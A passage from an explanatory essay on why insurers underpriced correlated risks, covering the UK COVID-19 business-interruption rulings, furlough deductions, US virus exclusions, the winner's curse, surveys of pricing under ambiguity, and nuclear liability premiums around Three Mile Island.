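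But the same is true of every other group of 50. If the country consists of 200 areas with 50 cases each, the test implies that no area's cases caused the closure, even though the cases together plainly did. The court concluded that the "but for" test fails when many similar events combine to produce a result and none of them is necessary or sufficient by itself. It treated each case that had occurred by the date of a government measure as an equally effective cause of that measure, so a business had to show only that at least one person within the radius had caught COVID-19 by then.

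As a fallback, the insurers argued that even if local cases were one cause, the far more numerous cases elsewhere were the overwhelmingly dominant one. The UK Supreme Court dismissed this weighing as unworkable and unreasonable, according to its summary of the ruling. The policies covered diseases that can spread widely, so it made little commercial sense for a business to lose its cover because an outbreak had also spread elsewhere.

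### How much income had the businesses lost?

Insurers could still have avoided most of the cost through the "trends clauses" that almost all the policies contained. Under these clauses, the insurer calculates a loss by estimating what the business would have earned if the insured event had not happened, using the previous year's results adjusted for trends affecting the business.

Suppose a theatre earned £200,000 in the spring of 2019 and nothing in the spring of 2020. The insurers argued that its loss should be measured against a spring of 2020 without the local cases of COVID-19 but with the rest of the pandemic. The theatre would still have been closed and earned nothing, so its loss would be zero. The Supreme Court required them to measure the loss against a spring without the pandemic at all. If ticket sales had been falling by 5% a year for unrelated reasons, the loss would then be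 £190,000.

The same reasoning applied to sales lost before the cover began. If COVID-19 had already cut a theatre's sales by 30%, the insurer could not use the lower figure as its starting point.

The insurers' argument had succeeded before, in *Orient-Express Hotels v Generali*. After a hurricane damaged a New Orleans hotel and much of the surrounding city, the hotel's insurer refused to pay for income the hotel would have lost anyway because the city was devastated. A panel of arbitrators that included George Leggatt agreed with the insurer, and Nicholas Hamblen upheld their decision in the English Commercial Court in 2010. In 2021, both men concluded that the case had been wrongly decided, and the Supreme Court overruled it.

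The court also read the access clauses more broadly than the High Court had. Some covered only "restrictions imposed" by a public authority, which the High Court took to mean measures with the force of law. The Supreme Court held that a clear and mandatory instruction could be enough. This mattered because the Prime Minister told businesses to close on March 20, a day before the regulations. The court also held that a business could be unable to use its premises even if part of them stayed open, so a restaurant that could sell only takeaway food might claim for its closed dining room.

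Fourteen of the 21 sample policies, from six of the eight insurers, provided cover. A later High Court ruling, reported by the law publisher ICLR, extended the causation test to clauses that required disease at the insured premises. So an insurer that had cut its radius from 25 miles to zero could still owe money for a national lockdown if someone on the premises had been infected.

### Was the ruling foreseeable?

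An underwriter pricing one of these policies in 2019 had good reason to expect a different result. *Orient-Express*, the leading decision on the subject, favoured insurers. The FCA itself initially suggested that most policies would not cover the pandemic, according to the law firm Linklaters in *Business interruption insurance test case*. The Supreme Court justices also disagreed about why the insurers should lose. Two of the five preferred the High Court's reading of the disease clause, which the other three thought untenable.

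Insurers therefore had better reason to be surprised by the legal outcome here than in the dispute over Merck's war exclusion, where no court had ever adopted their interpretation in similar circumstances. The surprise was over how to connect a local case of disease to a national closure. Insurers could already foresee that a notifiable disease might spread nationally, because the official list included cholera, plague and SARS, the respiratory disease that spread through parts of Asia in 2003, and the government could add a new disease at any time.

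Insurers could also have used narrower wording. RSA's clause excluded AIDS by name, so its drafters had considered which diseases they wanted to cover. The law firm Fieldfisher's *Outbreak of notifiable disease insurance extension* reports that after SARS, insurers increasingly limited cover to known diseases. Policies that listed the covered diseases did not include COVID-19, which nobody had identified when most policies began. Insurers that kept an open-ended definition had agreed to cover diseases that did not yet exist, but according to the ABI they had charged nothing for the possibility that one would become a pandemic.

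Insurers lost money because they had left national outbreaks out of their prices, and because a court then interpreted the local limits that might have protected them in a way they had not expected. A different ruling would have prevented most of the losses, but the premiums still would not have been based on a considered estimate of pandemic risk.

### What British insurers paid

Payments passed £1 billion by September 2021 (Ridley and Cohn, 2021, *UK COVID-19 Business Insurance Payouts Top One Billion Pounds*). The FCA's last set of data from insurers puts the total at £1.70 billion (*Business interruption insurance test case*, 2023), made up of £1.41 billion in final settlements and £295 million in interim payments on unsettled claims.

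| Date of the figures | Claims accepted | Policyholders who had received a payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 42,308 | 27,248 | More than £1.0 billion |
| September 2022 | 42,586 | 36,066 | £1.51 billion |
| March 2023 | 43,027 | 37,978 | £1.70 billion |

The full cost is higher than £1.70 billion. The FCA did not ask about contracts classed as large risks or policies with five or fewer claims, and insurers still owed money on some of the unsettled claims. Those claims tended to be big, with an average interim payment of about £275,000, compared with about £38,000 for a final settlement.

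In May 2020, before the test case began, the ABI expected its members to pay businesses just over £900 million for COVID-19 claims. The eventual cost was nearly twice that, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same policies. The cost was still manageable, because British insurers normally paid businesses about £7.8 billion a year for fires, floods, accidents and other everyday losses. The pandemic claims added the equivalent of less than three months of ordinary payments, spread over about three years.

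### Furlough and policy limits

Businesses and insurers kept arguing about the size of the payments long after the Supreme Court had settled whether insurers had to pay. The largest dispute concerned furlough, the scheme under which the government reimbursed much of the pay of employees who had stopped working. Business-interruption policies usually let the insurer deduct costs that the business saves because of the interruption, and insurers deducted the furlough money on that basis. The deductions came to about £1 billion, according to *Supreme Court Judgment in Business Interruption Insurance Appeal* by 3VB, a set of barristers' chambers whose members represented some of the policyholders.

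Suppose a hotel loses £100,000 in revenue and saves £20,000 on food and laundry. It pays its staff £40,000, of which the government's furlough scheme reimburses £30,000. The insurer owes £50,000 if the reimbursement counts as a saving and £80,000 if it doesn't. In the second case, the hotel ends up £30,000 better off than if it had stayed open.

The hotels and racecourses that sued made two main arguments. The first was that they had not saved any wages, because they still had to pay their staff before the government reimbursed them. The second was that they would have received furlough money whether or not anyone near their premises had caught COVID-19, so the insured event had not caused the saving.

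The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in April 2026, in *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd and others v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe SE* (2026). A business whose wage costs are reimbursed by the government is in the same economic position as one whose wage costs have fallen. The second argument was a version of the "but for" test, which the court had discarded in 2021 to the benefit of policyholders. If local cases of COVID-19 could cause a loss without passing that test, they could also cause a saving.

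Not all government help reduced the claims. In September 2020, many insurers promised not to deduct payments from the main small-business grant funds, according to HM Treasury's *Letter from the Economic Secretary to Huw Evans* (2020). But furlough saved insurers a large sum that no underwriter could have counted on. Without it, their bill might have been more than 50% higher.

Other disputes concerned aggregation, the rules for deciding whether several losses count as one when a policy limits the payment for each loss. The pub company Stonegate had about 760 venues and a limit of £2.5 million for each "single business interruption loss". If each venue had suffered its own loss, the limits would have added up to £1.9 billion. If the whole pandemic was one loss, Stonegate could recover only £2.5 million, plus some additional cover for extra costs. In 2022 the High Court grouped the losses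 around particular government decisions, which gave Stonegate several limits.

In the furlough case, the insurers' exposure again depended on a question they had probably not considered when setting the premium. The judge, Christopher Butcher, had also helped decide the original test case. By May 2026, HFW, the law firm that had represented the insurer Aviva in the furlough case, was describing furlough in *Furlough as a saving* (2026) as "one of the final unresolved issues" from the pandemic.

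### Why American insurers mostly won

American insurers had prepared for pandemic claims. In 2006, three years after SARS, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion for losses caused by any virus or bacterium that can make people ill. Citing SARS and avian flu as examples, ISO told state regulators that a pandemic might lead businesses to claim under property policies that insurers had never intended to cover disease.

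Most insurers had adopted this exclusion or a similar one by 2020. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, found that 83% of American business-interruption policies excluded viruses, disease or pandemics, and that 98% required physical loss.

Businesses filed more than 2,000 lawsuits over pandemic business-interruption claims. Many argued they had suffered "direct physical loss" because the virus had contaminated their premises or because government orders had stopped them from using their property. Most courts disagreed. A restaurant that had to close its dining room still had the same walls, tables and kitchen, and it could reopen without repairs. Federal appeals courts sided overwhelmingly with insurers. The highest courts of more than a dozen states, including New York, California and Pennsylvania, had also sided with insurers by the end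 of 2024.

There were a few exceptions. In 2022, Vermont's Supreme Court let the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls continue its lawsuit because it might be able to prove that the virus had physically altered its property. North Carolina's Supreme Court went further in December 2024, in *North State Deli v. Cincinnati Insurance*. It held that a group of restaurants, whose policies had no virus exclusion, were covered because an ordinary policyholder could understand "direct physical loss" to include losing the use of a dining room under a government order.

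On the same day, the North Carolina court ruled against the clothing retailer Cato, whose policy excluded viral contamination. The two decisions show how much the exclusion protected insurers. Without it, insurers relied on judges to accept their interpretation of the word "physical", and although most did, a few did not.

The 2006 exclusion is also evidence that insurers could have foreseen pandemic claims. American insurers had recognised the danger to property policies by then, and several insurers in the British test case belonged to international groups. British insurers, however, had deliberately agreed to cover some disease without physical damage, so they could not exclude all viruses without withdrawing that cover. They could still have listed the diseases covered, capped the payments, or excluded losses from national restrictions.

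### Could insurers have paid for the lockdowns?

Insurers paid for only a small part of what businesses lost. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, estimated in April 2020 that closures were costing US businesses with 100 or fewer employees between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. US home, car and business insurers together had about $800 billion in capital to back all their policies. Paying for the closures would have used up that capital in two to three months.

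The trade group had an interest in a high estimate, because some state legislators wanted to make insurers pay despite the exclusions. But even if the estimate was five times too high, insurers would have run out of capital in 9 to 16 months, with nothing left for that year's hurricanes.

British insurers made a similar argument in May 2020, when the ABI warned that paying claims they had not charged for could threaten their ability to pay other policyholders. Insurers later paid £1.7 billion without a general crisis, but they accepted only about 43,000 claims, whereas the ABI was warning about paying businesses whether or not their policies covered the pandemic. If all 370,000 businesses that the test case might have affected had received the average payment of about £45,000, the bill would have been nearly £17 billion, more than twice what insurers normally paid businesses in a year.

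Explicit pandemic cover is now available, but premiums start from £5,000 a year according to Gallagher's *Pandemic business interruption insurance*, which a small pub could not easily afford. The pub's old disease extension was cheap because the insurer expected to pay for one closed pub at a time.

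## What did the three errors have in common, and could they have been foreseen?

Asbestos, NotPetya and the pandemic cost insurers money in different ways, but each time insurers had promised to pay for a risk without working out what it might cost. The table compares the three cases, using British policies for the pandemic.

| | Asbestos | Cyberattacks under property policies | Pandemic business interruption |
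|---|---|---|---|
| Did the policy name the risk? | It named disease, but not asbestos disease | Some policies named malicious code or corrupted data | It named notifiable disease, but not pandemics |
| Did insurers charge for it? | No known separate charge | Little or nothing | Sometimes for local outbreaks, but not for pandemics, according to insurers |
| What went wrong? | Insurers overlooked or underestimated future lawsuits, and the law changed | Insurers had no price for malware and did not expect one attack to hit many customers | Insurers did not expect a national closure, and a court read the local limits broadly |
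| How long did discovery take? | Decades | Weeks for the losses, and over six years for the last Merck settlement | Weeks for the losses, and ten months for the main ruling |
| Who had seen the danger? | Life insurers by 1918, doctors from the 1920s, Selikoff in 1964 and 1965 | The Prudential Regulation Authority in November 2016 | American drafters of standard policies in 2006 |

Insurers seem to have seldom estimated the new risk when they sold these policies. If an underwriter had put Merck's yearly chance of a ruinous cyberattack at one in 10,000, that figure would probably have been far too low, but a reinsurer or a regulator could have disputed it. The main exception is the asbestos reserves that insurers set after the lawsuits began, which were real estimates but still much too low.

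### Who in the industry knew

Other insurers whose work included pricing the same hazards handled them better. Life insurers use epidemic models to plan for years with many extra deaths, and European rules require them to hold capital against a pandemic. Trout reports that life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers took heavy losses. Decades earlier, life insurers had turned asbestos workers away while liability insurers covered the manufacturers.

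The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American insurers' claims on dedicated cyber policies were only 32.4% of premiums, which Trout takes as a sign that they had priced such attacks successfully. But about 90% of the NotPetya losses fell on other kinds of policy, so the attack hardly tested the cyber insurers' prices.

Trout concludes that insurers are competent at pricing risks they recognise, even very uncertain ones, but fail badly at "unknown unknowns", meaning risks they have not considered. The three cases are closer to recognised risks than to unknown unknowns. Insurers almost universally acknowledged silent cyber coverage when the British regulator asked about it in 2015 and 2016, and the American industry had written a virus exclusion in 2006. Some people in the industry knew about these risks, but the underwriters who priced the affected policies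 relied on records of past fires, floods and thefts, which did not include malware or lockdowns.

Terrorism insurance before September 11, 2001, followed the same pattern. Al Qaeda had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, so underwriters almost certainly knew that terrorists might attack an office building. Yet they neither charged for terrorism in standard commercial policies nor excluded it, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*.

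### Why a correlated risk gives no warning

Insurers usually learn from their claims that they have mispriced a risk, but when the risk is correlated, they may learn this too late to correct the price.

An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 0.1% chance of a full loss in any year, has an expected loss of $10 million a year, whether the losses are independent or all have the same cause. If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually receive between 4 and 16 claims a year, and more than 21 in fewer than one year in a thousand. If they all have the same cause, it will receive no claims in 999 years out of a thousand and owe $10 billion in the other.

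The insurer with correlated losses has a 97% chance of going 30 years without a claim. Suppose the true yearly chance of a loss is 1%, ten times what both insurers assumed. The insurer with independent losses would receive about 100 claims in the first year instead of 10, and would know that its estimate was too low. The insurer with correlated losses would still have a 74% chance of going 30 years without a claim. An underwriter could therefore charge a tenth of this cover's expected cost for a whole career and never see a claim.

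Correlation also raises the premium an insurer should charge, because the insurer needs enough capital to pay all the claims at once. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, considers an insurer that sells $1 billion of cover with a 1% chance that every policy pays out at once. If holding $1 billion in reserve costs 4% a year, the insurer has to collect $50 million in premiums, of which $10 million covers the expected loss and $40 million covers the cost of the reserve.

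By the same method, the insurer with 10,000 policies would need to charge about $1,100 per policy if its losses were independent and $41,000 if they all happened at once. An insurer that can use the same capital to back other business, such as hurricane cover, would need less than $41,000. But few customers would pay even a quarter of that amount for cover with an expected cost of $1,000.

If so, cheap and widespread cover for a correlated risk is a warning sign. Insurers that notice the correlation will either charge more than most customers will pay or stop selling the cover, so widely held cover will tend to come from insurers that haven't noticed it.

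### What competition does to a price

Even insurers whose estimates are right on average can end up charging too little, because customers tend to choose the lowest quote. Economists call this the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers introduced the idea in a 1971 study of auctions for offshore oil leases, described in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. The company that most overestimated the oil under a site tended to win the lease and earn a poor return. In insurance, the company that most underestimates the claims wins the customer.

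*Winner's Curse* (2009), by a GIRO working party of British actuaries, simulated this with up to ten identical insurers quoting for 10,000 risks. Their quotes averaged the correct price of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the customer always took the cheapest. The average winning quote was 94.39 with two insurers and 84.57 with ten. With ten, the loss ratio was 82.8%, compared with the 70% every insurer was aiming for.

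The table shows how far the lowest of several unbiased estimates falls below the correct figure on average, when the estimates have a standard deviation of 10% or 30%. This shortfall grows in proportion to the standard deviation, which is likely to be large for a new risk.

| Number of insurers | Shortfall with a 10% spread | Shortfall with a 30% spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% |
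| 5 | 12% | 35% |
| 10 | 15% | 46% |

These figures assume that high and low errors are equally likely. If insurers occasionally make very high estimates and the low ones cluster closer to the truth, the winning estimate among ten insurers with a 30% spread will be about 38% too low instead of 46%.

Insurers can allow for the problem by quoting more than they think the risk is worth. With ten insurers and a 46% shortfall, each would have to raise its quote by about 86% for the winning price to be right on average. Actuaries don't usually do this. Smith (2024) argues in *Insurance Ratemaking and Auction Theory* that the standard method, which adds a normal profit to expected costs, may set prices too low and leave insurers with less profit than they aimed for.

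Insurers can correct the error through experience, without any theory. As the GIRO Working Party points out, insurers that compete for the same business year after year will raise their prices when they see their loss ratios rise. A car insurer might need a year or two to do this, but a company insuring an asbestos manufacturer in 1955 would have needed several decades, and by then it would have sold many more policies at the same low price.

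Some insurers also charge too little on purpose. The Australian insurer HIH kept undercutting its competitors on public liability insurance because it needed cash to pay mounting losses, and eventually collapsed. According to the working party's summary, a 1994 study of American liability insurance by Scott Harrington and Patricia Danzon found that price-cutting by insurers with little of their own money to lose did more to explain the low prices of the early 1980s than the winner's curse did.

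The winner's curse is too small to explain the three cases by itself. It might roughly halve a price, but the insurers were often charging nothing for the risk. It also depends on insurers disagreeing about the risk, and most of them had made the same omission.

Competition can do more harm when only some insurers have noticed a risk. Suppose ten insurers offer a company property cover, and each independently has an 80% chance of noticing that its policy would pay for malware damage. Those that notice add a charge or an exclusion. The chance that all ten notice is 11%, so 89% of the time the company can get malware cover at no extra charge from an insurer that missed it. The insurers that noticed must then either drop the charge or exclusion or risk losing the customer, which is roughly the pressure that property insurers described to the British regulator.

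### How insurers price a risk they know is uncertain

Experiments on how insurers set prices seem to contradict this, because participants charged more when they were unsure of a risk. *Insurer ambiguity and market failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) brought together three postal surveys, of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers. Each survey asked for prices on hypothetical risks. The probability of a loss was well established in some versions and ambiguous in others, meaning that respondents had a best estimate but knew it was unreliable.

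For the first survey, researchers wrote to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society and received 463 usable replies. One scenario concerned a warranty on 100,000 computer components that would each cost $100 to repair. The table shows the actuaries' median prices as multiples of the expected loss.

| Best estimate of the chance of failure | Known chance, independent failures | Known chance, all fail together | Ambiguous chance, independent failures | Ambiguous chance, all fail together |
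|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Correlation made little difference to the price when the actuaries knew the probability. But when the probability was ambiguous and the failures were correlated, they charged ten or eleven times the expected loss for the two rarer risks. For the 1% risk, that price would have been fair if the true chance of failure had been 11%. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the pattern is strong. The six actuaries who refused to insure the risks had all received ambiguous versions.

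The second survey covered underwriters at 43 insurance companies, who returned 171 questionnaires. They priced cover for a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. For a leak from an underground chemical tank, their average price was $17,500 when the probability and size of the loss were both well established, and $32,300 when both were uncertain. The researchers told them to leave out expenses and profit, so even the lower price included a large margin for risk.

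Reinsurers behaved similarly, although only 123 of the 1,390 approached gave valid replies. For a defective product with a 0.5% chance of causing a loss, they charged 1.7 times the expected loss when the risk was well understood and 3.4 times when it was not. In follow-up interviews, they said they would probably sell the cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about the probability, but tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact.

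An insurer may add this margin more than once. An actuary may raise the estimate because the risk is ambiguous, and an underwriter who doesn't know this may raise it again. If each adds 50%, the customer pays 125% more than the expected loss, before expenses.

None of the respondents had real money at stake or could lose a customer by quoting too much, so market prices would probably be lower. But competition might not remove the whole margin. If ten underwriters quoted an average of $32,300 for the leaking tank, with a standard deviation of 30% of that average, the lowest quote would average about $17,400, still well above the expected loss of $10,000.

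Notes that some actuaries wrote on their questionnaires help explain how the same profession could charge nothing for malware or pandemics. Two of them started with an expected loss and increased it to allow for their doubts. One multiplied a $100,000 loss by a 1% probability to get $1,000, then scaled it up to about $1,450. The other multiplied the expected loss by a "confidence factor" of 1.25. An underwriter who works this way charges nothing for a risk that was never in the calculation, because multiplying an expected loss of zero still gives zero.

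The researchers told their respondents about the risk and gave them a best estimate. Nobody did that for an underwriter renewing Merck's property insurance in 2016. The experiments therefore measure what insurers do after they have noticed a risk, while the three historical cases mostly concern what insurers did before they noticed one.

After a disaster, insurers' behaviour is closer to what the experiments found. Most refused to cover terrorism after September 11, and many excluded asbestos and cyberattacks once the claims arrived. Insurers can therefore go from charging nothing for a new risk to charging several times the expected loss, or refusing to cover it, without charging a fair price in between. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) found that the dislike of ambiguity was strongest for unlikely losses, so the jump is probably largest for rare catastrophes.

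### When the law changes for many policies at once

A change in the law can also be a correlated risk. If the government bans fishing in certain waters, every boat that works there loses income on the same day. Shavell argues that this is the main reason insurers rarely sell cover against legal change. The largest exception is liability insurance. A doctor's malpractice policy pays what the doctor owes even if the law has changed since the policy was sold, so the insurer bears the risk that courts will make doctors liable for more.

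Shavell thinks insurers can tolerate this, because only the few policyholders who go on to cause harm will make larger claims. Insurers can also raise premiums at the next renewal. That works for a malpractice insurer selling claims-made policies, but the asbestos insurers had sold decades of occurrence policies that they could no longer change. A single ruling could raise their costs on all of those policies.

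Suppose a liability insurer expects 1,000 claims of $50,000 each on every year's policies. Chance alone will typically move the number of claims by about 3%, and by a smaller percentage if the insurer sells more policies. If a court then makes it easier to sue and 20% more claimants win, each year's policies cost another $10 million. An insurer with twenty years of policies still open to claims owes an extra $200 million, and one twice as large owes $400 million.

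Danzon (1984), in *Tort Reform and the Role of Government in Private Insurance Markets*, calls this "sociolegal risk" and also argues that covering more people does not reduce it. She proposed shorter time limits for lawsuits over slow-developing injuries. Baker (2004), in *Insuring Liability Risks*, gives it a separate name, "liability developments risk", because a long delay before claims is much more troublesome if the rules may change in the meantime.

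Shared wording has a similar effect. Insurers copy clauses from each other and from standard forms, so a court that interprets one policy may settle the meaning of hundreds of others, as in the British test case. The same kind of correlation helped American insurers, because nearly all the pandemic claims against them failed.

### What would a careful underwriter have charged?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. A 1918 warning about asbestos is easy to find now that we know asbestos cost insurers tens of billions of dollars. Baker writes that when insurers sold the old asbestos and pollution policies, "no one could have predicted the extent or cost" of the losses. Trout similarly defends the pandemic insurers, arguing that governments and markets also failed to foresee long lockdowns.

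Both are probably right about the size of the losses. But an underwriter can see that a policy needs a limit without being able to predict how much the policy will cost. Pricing each risk using only what people knew at the time is one way to test what was foreseeable. The probabilities below are illustrative, since no evidence from the period could have established them.

In the earlier asbestos example, a manufacturer's insulation makes 500 workers ill. The manufacturer owes $80,000 if the law stays as it was in the 1950s, and $20 million if courts become much more sympathetic to the workers. An underwriter in 1955 might have given that change a 1% chance, for an expected loss of about $280,000. An underwriter in 1968, after Texas had adopted strict liability, might have given it a 25% chance, for an expected loss of about $5.1 million.

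The 1955 estimate is about one-seventieth of what the manufacturer would eventually owe if the courts changed course, but it might have been reasonable at the time. In that case, the premium was not mispriced, even though it would have looked absurdly low by 1980. Still, in both 1955 and 1968, the manufacturer might have owed anywhere from $80,000 to $20 million, which was a good reason to cap the total payment or exclude asbestos disease.

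The cyber risk was easier to price, because a property underwriter could have used the rates that other underwriters were already charging for cyber insurance. But adding up the policy limits would have been more useful. An insurer with 200 policies that each covered corrupted data for up to $50 million had promised as much as $10 billion. It could have seen, without estimating any probabilities, that one piece of malware could cause a loss it couldn't afford.

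The pandemic underwriter had the best excuse, because no recent outbreak had closed British businesses nationwide and the leading court decision favoured insurers. Suppose that in 2019 the underwriter put the chance of a three-month national closure at one in 200 a year, and the chance of having to pay for it at one in four. For a pub that would lose £60,000 in such a closure, the expected loss is £75 a year, compared with £25 for local outbreaks. An extra £75 would hardly be noticeable in the premium.

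Capital would have cost far more. With 10,000 such pubs, the insurer could owe £600 million at once, and holding that much capital at 4% a year would cost £24 million, or £2,400 per pub. The insurer might have held less because it expected to win in court. But even a rough calculation would have shown that it could not offer unlimited pandemic cover at close to the old price. The new policies that name pandemics are expensive for the same reason.

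A careful underwriter would therefore probably have capped or withdrawn the cover in each case, by 1968 at the latest for asbestos. The underwriter's employer might have objected, because customers could have moved to a less careful competitor and in most years no disaster would have shown that the caution was justified. In the earlier example of 10,000 correlated policies, an underwriter who refused to sell the cover would have a 97% chance of looking too cautious for the full 30 years.

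Asbestos, NotPetya and the pandemic are also a biased sample, because they are well known only because they were expensive. Someone had warned about each, but people also warn about many risks that never cost insurers much. An insurer that had acted on every warning in Moulder's 2016 letter on cyber risk, for example, would have restricted a good deal of liability cover that NotPetya hardly affected.

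## Did insurers do better when they priced a new catastrophe deliberately?

To judge how often insurers price a new catastrophe correctly, it is fairer to look at dangers they recognised and chose to charge for, such as nuclear accidents, terrorism after 2001, and cyberattacks under dedicated cyber policies. We can't judge this from asbestos, NotPetya and the pandemic.

Nuclear power is the best-documented case. American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and no insurer had experience with a serious reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped a reactor owner's liability at $560 million. Insurers would cover only $60 million of that, and the government covered the rest. Nuclear liability premiums therefore reflect only the first part of the damage from a very large accident.

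### Pricing an accident that had never happened

In 1973, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Herbert Denenberg, used these premiums to estimate the chance of an accident when he testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood 1981) explains the calculation. The owner of a typical reactor paid $32,500 a year for the first $1 million of cover, $16,250 for each of the next four million, and so on down to $1,000 for each million between $40 million and the $95 million limit.

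The last $1 million of coverage pays out in full only if an accident does at least $95 million of damage, so its price should depend on how likely insurers think that is. Denenberg took 42% off the $1,000 premium for expenses, which left $580 for claims. Dividing $580 by $1 million gives a 0.058% chance per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), or about one such accident in 1,700 reactor-years. Wood applied the same method to the other slices of coverage.

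| Slice of cover | Annual premium per $1 million | Implied yearly chance of damage that large |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | 1 in 106 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | 1 in 265 |
| $11–20 million | $3,250 | 1 in 530 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | 1 in 1,060 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

A schedule like this is more informative than a single premium, because it prices small and large losses separately. But the price stops falling at $40 million, although an accident that does $95 million of damage must be rarer than one that does $41 million. According to Wood, the general manager of the insurance pools said this was because no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. The figure of 1 in 1,700 may therefore reflect a minimum charge for capital, and insurers may have thought such accidents were much less likely.

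Denenberg's method also assumes that insurers earned only normal profits and charged nothing for bearing risk. Wood doubted the second assumption. The method can't be extended beyond $95 million, because insurers refused to sell cover above that amount at any price. They may have thought larger accidents were too likely, or thought them very unlikely but been unable to spread so large a loss.

Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) raise a further objection in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. Reactor owners had to buy all the liability cover that was available, so insurers had little reason to care how they divided the premium between slices. The slices in Denenberg's schedule add up to $250,000 a year, which leaves $145,000 after expenses. That would pay for a $95 million accident once in about 655 reactor-years. Using the total premium instead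 of the top slice makes the implied chance of a full loss two and a half times as high.

### What Three Mile Island showed

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Insurers settled the public's damage claims for $25 million. American reactors had operated for about 500 reactor-years by then, with one accident of that size. The premiums that Denenberg used implied one per 1,060 reactor-years.

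The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, had published a much lower estimate in its *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The study traced sequences of equipment failures and other events that could cause an accident, and estimated the probability of each. Its results implied that an accident as costly as Three Mile Island would happen once in 33,000 reactor-years. Wood points out that any sequence the study missed would have made the estimate too low. The NRC later withdrew the study as an official document because its findings were unreliable.

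Wood concluded that the insurers' estimate was wrong by a factor of about two and the government's by a factor of 66. The insurers' premiums implied too low a risk, although he had expected insurers to be too cautious.

The accident is strong evidence against the government's estimate. If the true rate had been 1 in 33,000, the chance of such an accident in 500 reactor-years would have been only 1.5%. The accident is much weaker evidence for the insurers' estimate, because with one accident in 500 reactor-years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The insurers' figure falls within that range, but so would a figure ten times higher or ten times lower.

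### One in 400 or one in 20,000?

According to a 1981 study of premiums that Trout cites, insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government estimated once in 20,000. Trout says accident data later showed that the insurers were more accurate.

The 1981 study is the one by Chernick and colleagues, who were advising the NRC on how to insure against accidents that force an owner to close and dismantle a reactor. They used a more detailed version of the usual back-calculation:

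Chance of a major accident = premium × (1 − expense share) × share of losses from major accidents ÷ (cost of a major accident × adjustment)

For liability insurance, the average premium was $380,000 a year, expenses took 30%, and major accidents accounted for 99% of losses. The researchers assumed that each major accident would cost insurers $73 million to $93 million, which implies a chance of such an accident of roughly 1 in 280 to 1 in 350 before adjusting for investment income, refunds and any charge for risk. After making those adjustments and doing a similar calculation for insurance on the reactors themselves, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

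The premiums of two insurance pools that the utilities owned were much less informative. One of these pools could demand up to 14 times the annual premium from its members after an accident. Its premiums implied a chance of 1 in 277 if it planned to use that power and 1 in 2,173 if it didn't.

Trout describes the 1 in 400 as the insurers' estimate of how often a reactor's core would be damaged, but in the original study the figure covers accidents about as serious as those that would force an owner to dismantle the reactor. The government's 1 in 20,000 was for a core meltdown. Chernick and colleagues warned that the two figures were not strictly comparable, and noted that the government's researchers thought major damage to a reactor was much more likely than the accidents they had studied.

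Even if every meltdown had cost liability insurers the full $160 million they then covered, the government's estimate would have justified a premium of about $12,700 a year. Insurers charged an average of 30 times that.

The timing is a bigger problem for Trout's argument, because the study used premiums from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, large American reactors had operated for 416 reactor-years and had one accident serious enough to count. An insurer could have arrived at 1 in 400 by dividing one accident by 416 reactor-years. Denenberg's figures come from premiums set before the accident, so they are a better test of whether insurers could predict it.

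The 1 in 400 figure also depends on the assumption that insurers charged nothing extra for risk. Chernick and colleagues had some grounds for this, because the worst single accident would have cost American insurers $230 million after foreign reinsurance, only about 4% of a year's profits for a group of large insurers. But in the surveys described earlier, underwriters and reinsurers charged much more for a risk when they were unsure of its probability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves from the winner's curse. If nuclear insurers charged twice the expected loss, their premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 800, or about 1 in 1,600 if they charged four times the expected loss.

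Trout cites a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), as evidence that the insurers were right. NRC staff examined incidents at reactors and estimated the chance that each would have led to core damage. The total of these estimates fell sharply between the 1970s and the 1980s. Three Mile Island accounted for nearly all of the 1979 total. Taylor was confident about the trend but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute level, which is what matters for judging the insurers.

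A nuclear industry review had already concluded in 1982 that an earlier report from the same research programme overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of thirty, according to a letter from the NRC (1983). The reviewers were not neutral: they gave reactors credit for improvements made after Three Mile Island, and they added the reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the incidents from those years. Still, a disagreement this large makes the research a poor basis for choosing between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000.

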